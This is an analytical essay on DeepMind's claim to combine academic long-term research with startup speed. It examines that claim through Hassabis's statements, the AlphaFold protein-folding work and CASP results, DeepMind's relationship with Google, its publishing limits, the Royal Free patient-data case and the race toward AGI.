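# DeepMind's mix of academic ambition and startup speed as a model for research organizations

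## What Hassabis said about how DeepMind was organized

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 and sold it to Google in early 2014 for about £400 million. Their aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Hassabis led the company until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He has often presented DeepMind as a new way of organizing research that combines the long-term science of a university department with the speed and focus of a startup, funded by a large company.

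His own career had included both business and academic research. As a teenager he helped to develop Theme Park, a best-selling computer game. He then studied computer science at Cambridge, started a games company called Elixir, and took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He told Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, that this was "a pretty coordinated plan" and that he had always had a company like DeepMind in mind. The games company was meant to teach him how to run teams, and the doctorate to supply ideas that computer science lacked. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis killed Elixir by demanding too much of its engineers.

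### The statements, 2014 to 2019

The earliest dated remark about DeepMind as a place to do research comes from the abstract of a seminar at UCL on 9 May 2014, a few months after the company's sale. In that abstract, titled *General Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis (2014) described DeepMind as "a unique environment for long-term ambitious research to flourish in", with an interdisciplinary team, but did not mention startups.

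In a July 2015 interview in Wired UK, Hassabis called DeepMind a "hybrid" and a more efficient way of doing science. He contrasted it with the corporate laboratories Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and Microsoft Research, which he said had worked more like academic departments.

Around this time, Hassabis also told a Google event covered by IBTimes UK that the idea behind DeepMind had been "to create a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". The company then had just over 100 research scientists. It had almost 150 when he gave a lecture at the age of 39, which places the lecture between July 2015 and July 2016. He spoke there of "a moon-shot project that focuses on ambitious, long-term goals" and of combining the best of Silicon Valley startups with the best of MIT, UCL and Cambridge, according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*

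Hassabis described the mix twice more in February 2016. In Clemency Burton-Hill's profile for the Observer, on the 16th, he spoke of a blend of academia and startups and of an "Apollo programme for the 21st century". Eight days later, in a public lecture at Oxford, Hassabis (2016) credited academia with blue-sky thinking and collaboration across disciplines, and startups with "the focus and the energy and buzz and resources". He added that he wanted the best of academia and "how academia should function in an ideal world", which implies that it does not function that way now.

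Hassabis (2017) described DeepMind's organization most clearly in *Our collaborations with academia to advance the field of AI*, a post on the company's blog of 23 January 2017. He wrote of a "hybrid culture" that joins academia's "long-term scientific thinking" to "the speed and focus of the best start-ups". He recalled that in the 1990s industries such as finance had drawn on academic research but seldom shared what they built on it, and he contrasted this with DeepMind's habit of publishing, which had produced over 100 peer-reviewed papers by then. He also wrote that "we often talk about" the company this way, so the phrase was already in regular use there. An undated job advertisement, DeepMind's *Research Engineer*, similarly promised applicants a culture "combining academic and product-led environments". Most of these descriptions were addressed to people DeepMind wanted to hire, work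 with or impress, so they deserve the same skepticism as any employer's account of itself.

In the summer of 2019, Hassabis told Wired UK that scientists had thought science could not be organized in this way. By then, "startup" was coming to describe how DeepMind worked more than its size. Whipple had counted 700 employees at the end of 2018, 400 of them with PhDs. In December 2019, Hassabis (2019) wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that DeepMind was "no longer the tiny start-up" of 2010, and introduced a more seasoned leadership team for its second decade.

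### What each part was meant to fix

Hassabis's statements combine four features of DeepMind that are worth considering separately: a goal decades away, speed and focus in pursuing it, a concentration of talent, and a large backer's money and computers. Here, "hybrid model" refers to all four together, while Hassabis's phrase "hybrid culture" refers only to the blend of academic and startup habits.

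The distant goal makes up for the short horizon of startups, whose investors usually want a product within a few years. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind's first product was "clearly more than a decade away". The partners of Peter Thiel, the company's first big investor, kept asking where the product was. According to Mallaby, Hassabis replied that this was the biggest invention in human history and asked whether they really wanted him to name a product. A stock-market listing would have given him even less time. He told Whipple that the life of a listed company's chief executive is "just earnings calls and quarterly targets, not pure fundamental research".

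Universities need speed and focus, and so do the older corporate laboratories if the remark in Wired UK is right. A university department is made up of small groups that choose their own problems, and its head cannot move forty people on to a single one. Hassabis described the alternative most concretely in the Oxford lecture. He said that researchers with a very distant goal need short-term "waypoints" to tell whether they are getting nearer to it, and that DeepMind had a whole team working on benchmarks.

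DeepMind took many of these waypoints from video games. A game has a score, so researchers can see at once whether a change improved their algorithm, and they can run thousands of trials in parallel. Hassabis thought the field had been held back because researchers who write their own tests tend to make them suit their algorithms without meaning to. Using games designed by outsiders removed that bias. In DeepMind's work with the Atari 2600, a games console popular in the 1980s, a single program had to learn many different games with the same settings. It received only the raw pixels, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and had to maximize the score. After a night of training, it played Space Invaders better than any human. Such results help a manager direct research because they arrive quickly and leave little room for argument. Much of science has no such score, so this way of checking progress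 on a long project works less well there.

The third claim is that research benefits from gathering experts from different fields in one place. Universities scatter the experts in any one subject over many cities, and their departments separate neuroscientists from computer scientists. DeepMind brought them together, and Hassabis valued the staff he called "glue people", who could spot connections between teams. By February 2016 he had about 200 research scientists and engineers, which he thought was probably one of the largest groups in the world working on the subject. In the 2019 post he still held this view, writing that breakthroughs "happen faster when different disciplines come together". Universities lose some researchers this way, since the people a company gathers have left, or never taken up, posts elsewhere. The 2017 post can be read partly as a response to this concern. In it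 Hassabis announced courses that DeepMind staff would teach at UCL and Oxford and noted that a number of his researchers kept university affiliations. He also listed laboratories, including ones at Alberta, Montreal and New York University, whose doctoral students DeepMind sponsored to follow their own priorities.

The slogan tends to obscure the role of money. The Oxford lecture lists "resources" among the things startups contribute. The 2017 wording leaves them out, although the earlier version in Wired UK had included the big company. By then DeepMind's resources were Google's. Thiel had invested about $2 million for half of the company in 2010, and Mallaby said that spending on research in London rose to nearly a billion dollars a year under Google. A backer on that scale supplies what both universities and startups lack, since university groups don't have the computers and startup founders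 spend their time raising the next round. Such backing is also what an imitator would find hardest to copy. A university's managers can adopt faster reviews and clearer goals, and a startup can hire professors, but neither can obtain Google's data centres through a management decision.

Hassabis said the arrangement is "more efficient", but that is difficult to establish because no university department had the same people and budget over the same ten years.

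### A recipe, or a description after the fact

Hassabis spoke of a coordinated plan in 2018, and he was describing his career, so his remark is weak evidence that the founders had the hybrid model in mind in 2010. The founders' earlier accounts are about science. In *From academia to industry*, prepared for a student workshop at Imperial College, Legg (2014) wrote that their vision was to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how networks in the brain work, to create artificial agents with general intelligence. Legg also promised the students some account of how DeepMind performed research, but as a separate item.

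Hassabis's approach to investors, as far as Mallaby described it, was also about things other than organization. He caught Thiel's interest at a conference by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, and made his actual pitch at Thiel's house the next day. No business plan, investor pitch or interview from before the sale has come to light in which Hassabis describes a blend of university and startup. That is only weak evidence that the idea came later, since a founder asking for money for a decade of research would naturally talk about what the research could achieve before how he would manage it. But in 2010 DeepMind still lacked one part of the hybrid model, a large backer. It got one in 2014, and Hassabis began to describe the blend in public after that. Most likely, the founders had the distant goal and the habits of a startup from the beginning, and the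 formula came later, as a description of what the sale had made possible.

Hassabis may have pitched DeepMind differently earlier on. Elon Musk invested in the company before the sale, partly because, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026, roughly "DeepMind's past"), Hassabis had portrayed it as a Manhattan Project with himself as its Oppenheimer. The essay is second-hand, drawn from the biography and a documentary, and its author describes the contents as mostly gossip. But its account fits what Hassabis told Mallaby directly. DeepMind's first office was near the London crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard is supposed to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and Hassabis found this perfect, "because we are the new Manhattan Project".

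### Apollo, the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs

The Manhattan Project comparison was about gathering all the best people in one team so that nobody would have to race, rather than about efficient research. A book review on the forum LessWrong quotes a passage from Mallaby's biography in which Hassabis imagines "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center", working single-mindedly on safe superintelligence. OpenAI's founding in 2015, with Musk among the founders, ended the hope of avoiding a race. The comparison also fits poorly with DeepMind's hybrid culture, because the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos worked in secret, while DeepMind in 2017 was advertising how much it published. Whipple called DeepMind "a Manhattan Project of computing" for a different reason, which was that Google did not expect a quick profit.

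Apollo was the more public comparison, and Hassabis also used it in different ways. In 2015 he used it to describe the quality of the people and the pace of the work. In his Royal Television Society lecture he used it to describe ambitious, long-term goals. The comparison is fair for people and ambition, but not for most of what made Apollo manageable. In 1961 President Kennedy set a goal that anyone could check, which was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely by the end of the decade. Congress paid for it with public money and could ask what it was getting. The engineers had enormous problems to solve, but they knew the physics of getting to the Moon. DeepMind needed to be a research laboratory because its researchers did not know what intelligence required.

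AGI also has no agreed endpoint. In the Oxford lecture, Hassabis described it as AI that is "flexible, adaptive and inventive", copes with the unexpected, and uses the same algorithms for a wide range of tasks. Ten years later, the definition had become more demanding. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the opening essay of a new platform for debate about AGI, which Hassabis and Legg direct with James Manyika of Google. The directors define AGI there as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The month before, Nolan had reported Hassabis telling his staff that it was close at hand. The two remarks are compatible, but deciding whether AGI has been achieved requires a judgement that NASA did not have to make about landing on the Moon. Without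 an agreed endpoint, DeepMind's managers had to rely more on the waypoints, and on their own judgement in choosing them.

Hassabis rejected the comparison with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, but it may be the closest of the three. He was right that its best-known scientists had the kind of freedom academics have. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory there, worked largely on what interested him. But the laboratory could also organize research around a goal. Mervin Kelly, who directed its research, wanted an electronic replacement for the vacuum tubes and mechanical relays of the telephone network, and after the Second World War he set up a group to study the physics of solids. *The Idea Factory* (2012), Jon Gertner's history of the laboratory, describes how Kelly deliberately mixed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, and put theorists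 alongside experimenters. Members of that group invented the transistor in December 1947. Bell Labs therefore had long-term funding from a very large company, several disciplines in one building and a practical goal some years off more than sixty years before DeepMind. Hassabis could fairly claim that DeepMind differed in having a single declared goal for the whole organization and, at least in its early years at Google, no equivalent of the telephone network to maintain.

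## AlphaFold as the test of the model

DeepMind combined long projects with frequent reviews. Every six months, senior managers reviewed priorities, reorganized some projects and moved people between them, especially engineers. Most projects lasted two to four years, so a team went through several reviews before it had to show a final result. In 2026, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, described the strategy of the previous nine years as "a concrete goal every project is focused on", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. A professor with a five-year grant has more security than a DeepMind team had, but can't bring in engineers from another laboratory when an experiment starts to work.

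Moving people around helps only if someone notices which project needs them. Hassabis looked to the glue people, who were expert in several fields, to do this. DeepMind also employed many people with a background in a second discipline. "Ex-physicists, ex-biologists, we just have them lying around generally," Hassabis says in Kahn's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020).

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, shows how fast DeepMind's managers could add people to a promising idea. The project was about 18 months old in early 2016. Its first paper, published in December 2014, described a neural network that predicted expert players' moves and had four authors. The paper on the full program, published thirteen months later, had twenty. But few research groups were working on Go, and the program had no use outside the game. Predicting protein structures was a harder test of DeepMind's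 way of working, because dozens of university groups had studied the problem for decades and independent judges assessed the results.

### A team of generalists

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape was slow and expensive. Kahn cites a University of Toronto estimate that X-ray crystallography took about a year and $120,000 per protein. In 2020 biologists knew of more than 200 million proteins and had determined the shapes of fewer than 200,000. Calculating the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for about fifty years. Trying every arrangement on a computer would take longer than the age of the universe.

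Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since 2009, when he came across Foldit, an online game whose players fold proteins for points. Soon after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind gave the problem to about half a dozen machine learning researchers and engineers. "It's part of our philosophy that we start with generalists," Hassabis told Kahn. The team first hoped to reuse AlphaGo's method, in which a program improves by playing against itself, but protein folding has no opponent. So they used supervised learning, training a network on proteins whose sequence and shape biologists already knew.

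DeepMind brought in a specialist later, in late 2017, when Hassabis recruited John Jumper, a physicist who had worked at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York that simulates proteins. The next year DeepMind enlarged the team and made Jumper its research lead, according to the Gairdner Foundation's *John Jumper*. He had finished his doctorate only about six months earlier, and few universities would have put someone so junior in charge of a project that size. The team eventually had about 20 members, only two of them with a background in biology, according to Williams (2020), in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges*. But it had help from an established academic, David Jones of University College London, who had worked on structure prediction since the early 1990s. Jones is a co-author of *Protein structure prediction using multiple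 deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, which describes the first AlphaFold.

Jumper also told Williams that for roughly the first half of each six-month cycle, the team tried ideas and accuracy stayed flat. "Some despair would set in, every single time," Jumper said. Then something would work, and the results would improve before stalling for another three months. A manager who judged the project monthly might well have stopped it.

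### The contests of 2018 and 2020

John Moult, a biologist at the University of Maryland, started the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, and it has taken place every two years since. The organizers persuade laboratories to share structures they have not yet published, so entrants cannot fit their methods to the answers. Entrants receive only the proteins' sequences and submit predictions, which assessors compare with the laboratory results.

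The main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. As a rough guide, Mohammed AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, put random guesses at about 20, the right overall shape at about 50, and a structure with all the small details right at above 90. AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, had entered the 2018 contest and done badly.

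In 2018 AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 proteins that entrants had to model from scratch, while its nearest rival did so for three. Those counts exaggerate the margin, since AlphaFold's average lead on the hardest proteins was around six points, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020).

The method built on work that several university groups had done over the previous seven years. These groups compared versions of the same protein from many species and looked for pairs of positions that tended to mutate together, since such pairs probably touch in the folded chain. Jinbo Xu, in Chicago, had trained deep networks to predict which pairs touch. AlphaFold's network predicted how far apart each pair was, giving a probability for every range of distances. The program then turned these probabilities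 into an energy-like score and adjusted the chain step by step to lower it. The team had prepared a more complicated way of assembling the structure, but dropped it halfway through the contest when it found that the simple one was accurate enough.

Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reports that DeepMind tried to improve this system but "eventually hit the wall". The team replaced it with a completely different one for 2020. AlphaFold 2 takes in the related sequences directly and keeps two tables, one of the sequences and one of the relations between pairs of amino acids, which repeatedly update each other. The network then produces the positions of the atoms themselves and runs its output through the whole process again to refine it.

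AlphaFold 2's median GDT score was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method and about 1.4 Å for the width of a carbon atom. The lead on the hardest proteins had grown to 25 points. AlphaFold 2 was best for 88 of the 97 targets, whereas the 2018 version had been best for about a third. Moult said that the system had "largely solved" the problem, which here meant predicting the shape of a single protein chain. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

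### AlQuraishi's explanation

The best-known account of why DeepMind won comes from AlQuraishi, who revised it as he learned more. After the first contest, he estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from excellent engineering. Most of the ideas were already in circulation. Xu had independently proposed predicting distances and published the proposal a few weeks before the results. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, used the older method of predicting contacts but had a much better program for folding the chain. Together they knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold, but they were competitors and worked largely in secret.

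AlQuraishi blamed the contest for part of this. Groups held back their discoveries until the results came out, so the field in effect shared its findings once every two years. The team of about ten people at DeepMind could share theirs with each other every day. They also had professional software engineers, whom university laboratories almost never employ at competitive salaries. He called the result "a serious indictment of academic science", since the universities had perhaps a few hundred people on the problem and decades of experience.

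AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies. They had far more reason than Alphabet to care about protein shapes, and for certain families of proteins, some held private collections of structures at least as large as the public one. Yet they had spent almost nothing on general prediction methods, preferring to work on particular drugs. This criticism is fair as far as basic research goes, but the companies had a commercial reason for their neglect, which AlQuraishi himself described two years later. Most of the cost of a new drug comes in the later stages of development, so even perfect prediction of protein shapes would not change the economics much in the short term.

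In 2020 he credited the people on the team first and the organization second. DeepMind's researchers had little administrative work, stayed in the same job for years and were all "rowing in the same direction". Eighteen of them shared first place on the team's CASP summary, which would be very hard to arrange in a university, where a young scientist's career depends on being first author. But he no longer praised DeepMind's openness. A company can encourage free exchange among its own researchers and still be secretive towards everyone else. In 2018 DeepMind's researchers had explained their method well enough for other groups to reproduce it, but in 2020 they gave a talk with hardly any detail.

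The full paper and code, released in July 2021, changed AlQuraishi's mind on another point. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), he wrote that the system contained the equivalent of six or seven solid research papers, with conceptual advances unrelated to engineering or computing power. The view that DeepMind simply executed other people's ideas better therefore fits the first AlphaFold fairly well, but not the second. This matters for Hassabis's claim because a company that only executes other people's ideas quickly would be a good engineering firm, but no substitute for a university department.

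### How much credit the organization deserves

The strongest alternative explanation for AlphaFold's success is data. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of about 170,000 structures. At the Toronto estimate of $120,000 each, these would have cost about $20 billion to determine, most of it public money. Hassabis called this "just about enough data" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). The system also needed public collections of gene sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections, mostly of sequences from soil, seawater and other environments, average accuracy fell by 6.1 points. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) likewise described AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work. But every entrant could download the same archive, so the data explains why someone could solve the problem around 2020 but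 does little to explain why DeepMind was the one to solve it.

The problem was also well defined before DeepMind took it up, because CASP gave everyone a clear score and an impartial judge. DeepMind deserves some credit for choosing it. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Moult said the company picked a problem on which it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. DeepMind had taken the same approach with Atari games, but in biology others had already spent a quarter of a century building the scoring system.

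Computing power matters less than many people assumed. The final training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which was a lot for a university group but not for a large technology company. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi concluded that careful software had made brute force unnecessary, and he praised the team's "computational frugality". But the eleven days don't include the work on designs that the team tried and abandoned. Testing designs takes both computers and staff, and AlQuraishi had argued in 2018 that DeepMind could find the simple final method only because it could test so many alternatives quickly.

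Money is the hardest cause of DeepMind's success to separate from its organization. Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses, and Williams reported that the company had a reputation for paying new PhDs £250,000 a year. A university that copied the six-month reviews but paid ordinary academic salaries would lose its engineers. Yet the drug companies had money and did not produce AlphaFold. Neither did D. E. Shaw Research, which had a billionaire's backing, a long horizon and plenty of engineering talent, but concentrated on simulating the physics of molecules. DeepMind had a large group of people among the best in the world at machine learning, which the others lacked, at a time when machine learning turned out to be the right tool. The hybrid model helped DeepMind gather that group and probably sped up the work by several years, though part of the success came from betting on the right technique.

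University groups' progress after the 2020 contest gives some idea of how many years ahead DeepMind was. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second that year with a system that used some of DeepMind's 2018 ideas, and Baker called it a "very distant second". By June 2021, before DeepMind published its method, the group had used the sparse outline given at the contest to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. OpenFold, a project that AlQuraishi helped to lead, then rebuilt AlphaFold 2 from the published description, including the training code that DeepMind had not released. By 2022 OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

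The six-month lead understates DeepMind's advantage, because Baker's group already knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how. AlQuraishi thought the right comparison was with how long universities would have taken without AlphaFold. He first guessed ten years, while a friend guessed two, and after reading the paper he settled on at least five or six. This is one expert's estimate, and nobody can check it.

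Baker's career is also a reason not to dismiss universities. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Hassabis and Jumper for predicting protein structures, and the other half went to Baker for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. Baker's work grew out of Rosetta, a set of programs that dozens of laboratories develop together. AlQuraishi found this kind of academic collaboration missing among the groups at CASP, but Rosetta's lasted more than twenty years without a company to run it.

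### Messier biology

AlQuraishi called DeepMind's approach "fast and focused" and thought funders should try it on other problems, perhaps in climate science, but he did not want science as a whole to work this way. Experienced staff, close coordination and a fixed goal are "great for answering questions but not for asking them", he wrote, and in most of biology the interesting part is deciding what to ask. He also thought the speed had a drawback. Over ten years, several laboratories would have published different partial solutions, some of them useful elsewhere. When one team solves a problem in four years, its rivals find it hard to publish other solutions, and only the version that worked becomes widely known.

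Hassabis's criteria for choosing a problem are close to AlQuraishi's description of what suits DeepMind. In the conversation with Manyika, he listed three: an enormous space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective to maximize or minimize. Hassabis said that "a lot of problems" qualify, but AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to run out of them quickly after proteins. AlQuraishi predicted that it would next tackle groups of proteins bound together and proteins bound to DNA, would solve only parts of the problem of how drugs bind, and would find it much harder to work out how proteins function and move.

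By 2026 this forecast had held up fairly well. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its lead was again short, and within about six months researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. Biologists have used AlphaFold's free database of more than 200 million predicted structures in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. But many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how molecules will bind. Moult told Scientific American that a "whole string of these problems" remained. Hassabis has not yet achieved his larger aim, a simulation of a whole cell good enough to replace many laboratory experiments.

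AlQuraishi had also predicted that DeepMind's protein researchers would scatter once no single problem was worth the whole team's time, and that the company would become more like a set of ordinary academic groups with better funding. The researchers did scatter, and by August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Many of its members had moved more than a year earlier, some to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and others to projects built on Google's Gemini models. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group developed some of the methods AlphaFold drew on, saw no reason for the team to carry on if it was already done.

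## What happened to the model inside Google

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google largely to have more time for research. He has said that raising money had left him about a tenth of his time for it, and he did not want to run a public company. He told Whipple that under Google he could "be behind the scenes and get on with my science".

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed the money. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the Economist's magazine 1843, reported that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for research by making games. In a Reuters investigation republished by bdnews24 (2025), people familiar with the decision said the founders saw the sale as a way to survive. Both may be right, since a company with a year or two of cash and no product still needs money for the following decade. Google has never disclosed the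 price. Hodson gives $600 million, while three of Reuters's sources put it at about $650 million. Hassabis owned 21% of the company. In a 2024 documentary he praised the deal for letting DeepMind "not deal with products, do pure research".

### A laboratory with one customer

In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million. It spent about £200 million on staff and covered roughly a sixth of its costs by billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Alphabet later wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Between 2020 and 2024, according to Reuters, DeepMind earned more than $7.8 billion in revenue and used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses. All of the revenue came from inside Alphabet. Because Alphabet's companies agree these prices among themselves, the revenue is weak evidence of whether the research was worth the money.

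Hassabis's rule for dealing with Google's product teams was "push, not pull". Researchers would offer the teams results they might find useful, but the teams would not decide what the researchers worked on. A separate group at DeepMind handled this work and helped cool Google's data centres more efficiently and extend the battery life of Android phones. Some people at Google were unimpressed. One employee told Hodson that DeepMind publicized its data-centre savings so that it could "claim some value added within Alphabet".

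The rule seems to have held even when DeepMind had a chance to make money. In December 2015 a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, visited DeepMind to discuss using AI for financial trading. Hassabis told the visitors about his Apollo programme to solve intelligence and then everything else. One person familiar with the meeting told Reuters that talk of markets sounded "grubby" after that. DeepMind pursued the trading project alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Their system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis was more interested in other things and the project faded away. This is good evidence that commercial work did not crowd out research in those years, though an Alphabet shareholder might call the project a waste.

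DeepMind's arrangement with Google relied on a few tolerant people at Alphabet. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive, had wanted to build an AI company from the start. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, was known for reining in loss-making subsidiaries, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated". Page stepped down as chief executive at the end of 2019.

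### The attempts to gain independence

The founders had tried to protect DeepMind by contract. DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement in the year before the sale, according to a person familiar with the agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Hodson reported that all three founders sat on this board, but nobody has published a list of its members. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

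Hassabis also wanted more independence for the whole company. When Google reorganized under Alphabet in 2015, he asked for DeepMind to become a separate unit, as Google's self-driving car project soon did. Porat and other executives refused. They argued that AI was too important to Google's strategy to separate, and that DeepMind, unlike the car project, had no prospect of outside customers. In 2017 Hassabis and other DeepMind leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they still planned to break away. The founders asked Google for a legal structure like that of a non-profit, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

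Google told Reuters in 2025 that DeepMind had looked for the best structure for its goals and that this "evolves over time". Alphabet's refusal was reasonable because it was paying all the bills. But the episode is a warning about having only one backer for anyone who wants to copy the hybrid model. DeepMind's founders had no other income, so they could not become independent without Alphabet's agreement.

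### Limits on publishing

In 2017 Hassabis described publishing as part of what set DeepMind apart from secretive industries. Two years later, some of his researchers complained to Hodson that they needed several layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. DeepMind explained that it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. Hodson thought the secrecy could damage the academic atmosphere that kept researchers loyal.

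The later restrictions on publishing had more to do with competitors. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Some Alphabet leaders have since called Google's delay in releasing its own chatbot a missed opportunity. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back strategically important ones on generative AI for six months. DeepMind said the new rules still allowed its researchers to publish and contribute to the field.

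AlphaFold 3 led to a similar dispute. Nature published the paper in May 2024 without the code that other scientists needed to check and extend the work, and many of them protested in an open letter. DeepMind released the code for academic use that November. By then Isomorphic Labs was using the technology commercially.

A six-month delay in publishing weakens the hybrid model, because young researchers need publications if they want to return to a university. A laboratory that pays well can still hire them, but it can no longer also offer an academic's freedom to publish. The delay is still shorter than many journals take to review a paper, and a company has no duty to give its rivals a product.

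### Patient records at the Royal Free

Some of the habits that served DeepMind well in games caused trouble in medicine. In 2015 it began work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom knew nothing about it. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law. In Whipple's summary, the trust had not done enough to inform patients before handing over the data.

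The finding was against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the records, but DeepMind accepted part of the blame. It wrote on its blog that in its hurry to be useful it had underestimated the complexity of the National Health Service and its rules on patient data, and had focused too much on what doctors wanted and too little on patients. This was an unusually direct admission that moving fast had caused the problem. A hasty experiment on an Atari game affects nobody else if it fails, but the Royal Free's patients had a legal interest in how the trial was set up, and DeepMind's engineers could not correct that in the next version of the app.

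DeepMind had tried to prepare for such concerns by appointing an Independent Review Panel for its health work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017, and people familiar with the matter told Hodson that he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, replied that its members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality, and that this made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

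In November 2018, Google took over DeepMind's health unit. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who ran it, had promised in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice of the change. It said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products. Even if Google kept to those terms, DeepMind had no power to enforce a promise about its owner's future conduct.

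### Speed and the race to AGI

Many people who work on AI safety object to the speed itself. A startup hurries because a rival may finish first. If several rich laboratories hurry like this on the same dangerous technology, each gives the others a reason to release systems sooner and test them less. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

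DeepMind's history gives this argument some support. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what DeepMind might do, and in a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Around 2019, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, an OpenAI executive proposed to Hassabis that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two would work together so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined. People who know him say safety is always a paramount concern for him and that he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. The heads of other laboratories believe the same about themselves, which makes it hard for any of them to stand aside.

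Hassabis says he did not choose the pace. In 2025 he told the Guardian that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold. His record before ChatGPT makes this believable. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow safety rules, but did not release the chatbot to the public. But his account does not explain why he turned down OpenAI's offer in 2019, when no competitor's product was forcing him to hurry.

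### From the merger to August 2026

ChatGPT also settled the question of DeepMind's independence. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, who by then ran both Google and Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and made Hassabis head of the new Google DeepMind. Hassabis had tried for years to keep Google's managers at a distance, and he was now one of the most senior of them. His researchers now worked on Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and much of its search engine, and "push, not pull" made little sense for a laboratory that was building the product itself.

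Hassabis still described the change in the language of startups. On a podcast in April 2026, he said that Google DeepMind had needed to return to its "startup or entrepreneurial roots" and "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). In 2017, by contrast, a startup's speed was a way of reaching a distant scientific goal, and DeepMind had almost nothing to ship. Hassabis also said that the merger had brought computing power that DeepMind previously lacked at scale. DeepMind may therefore have had less of Google's hardware in its first nine years there than the slogan suggested, and it got more by moving closer to Google's products.

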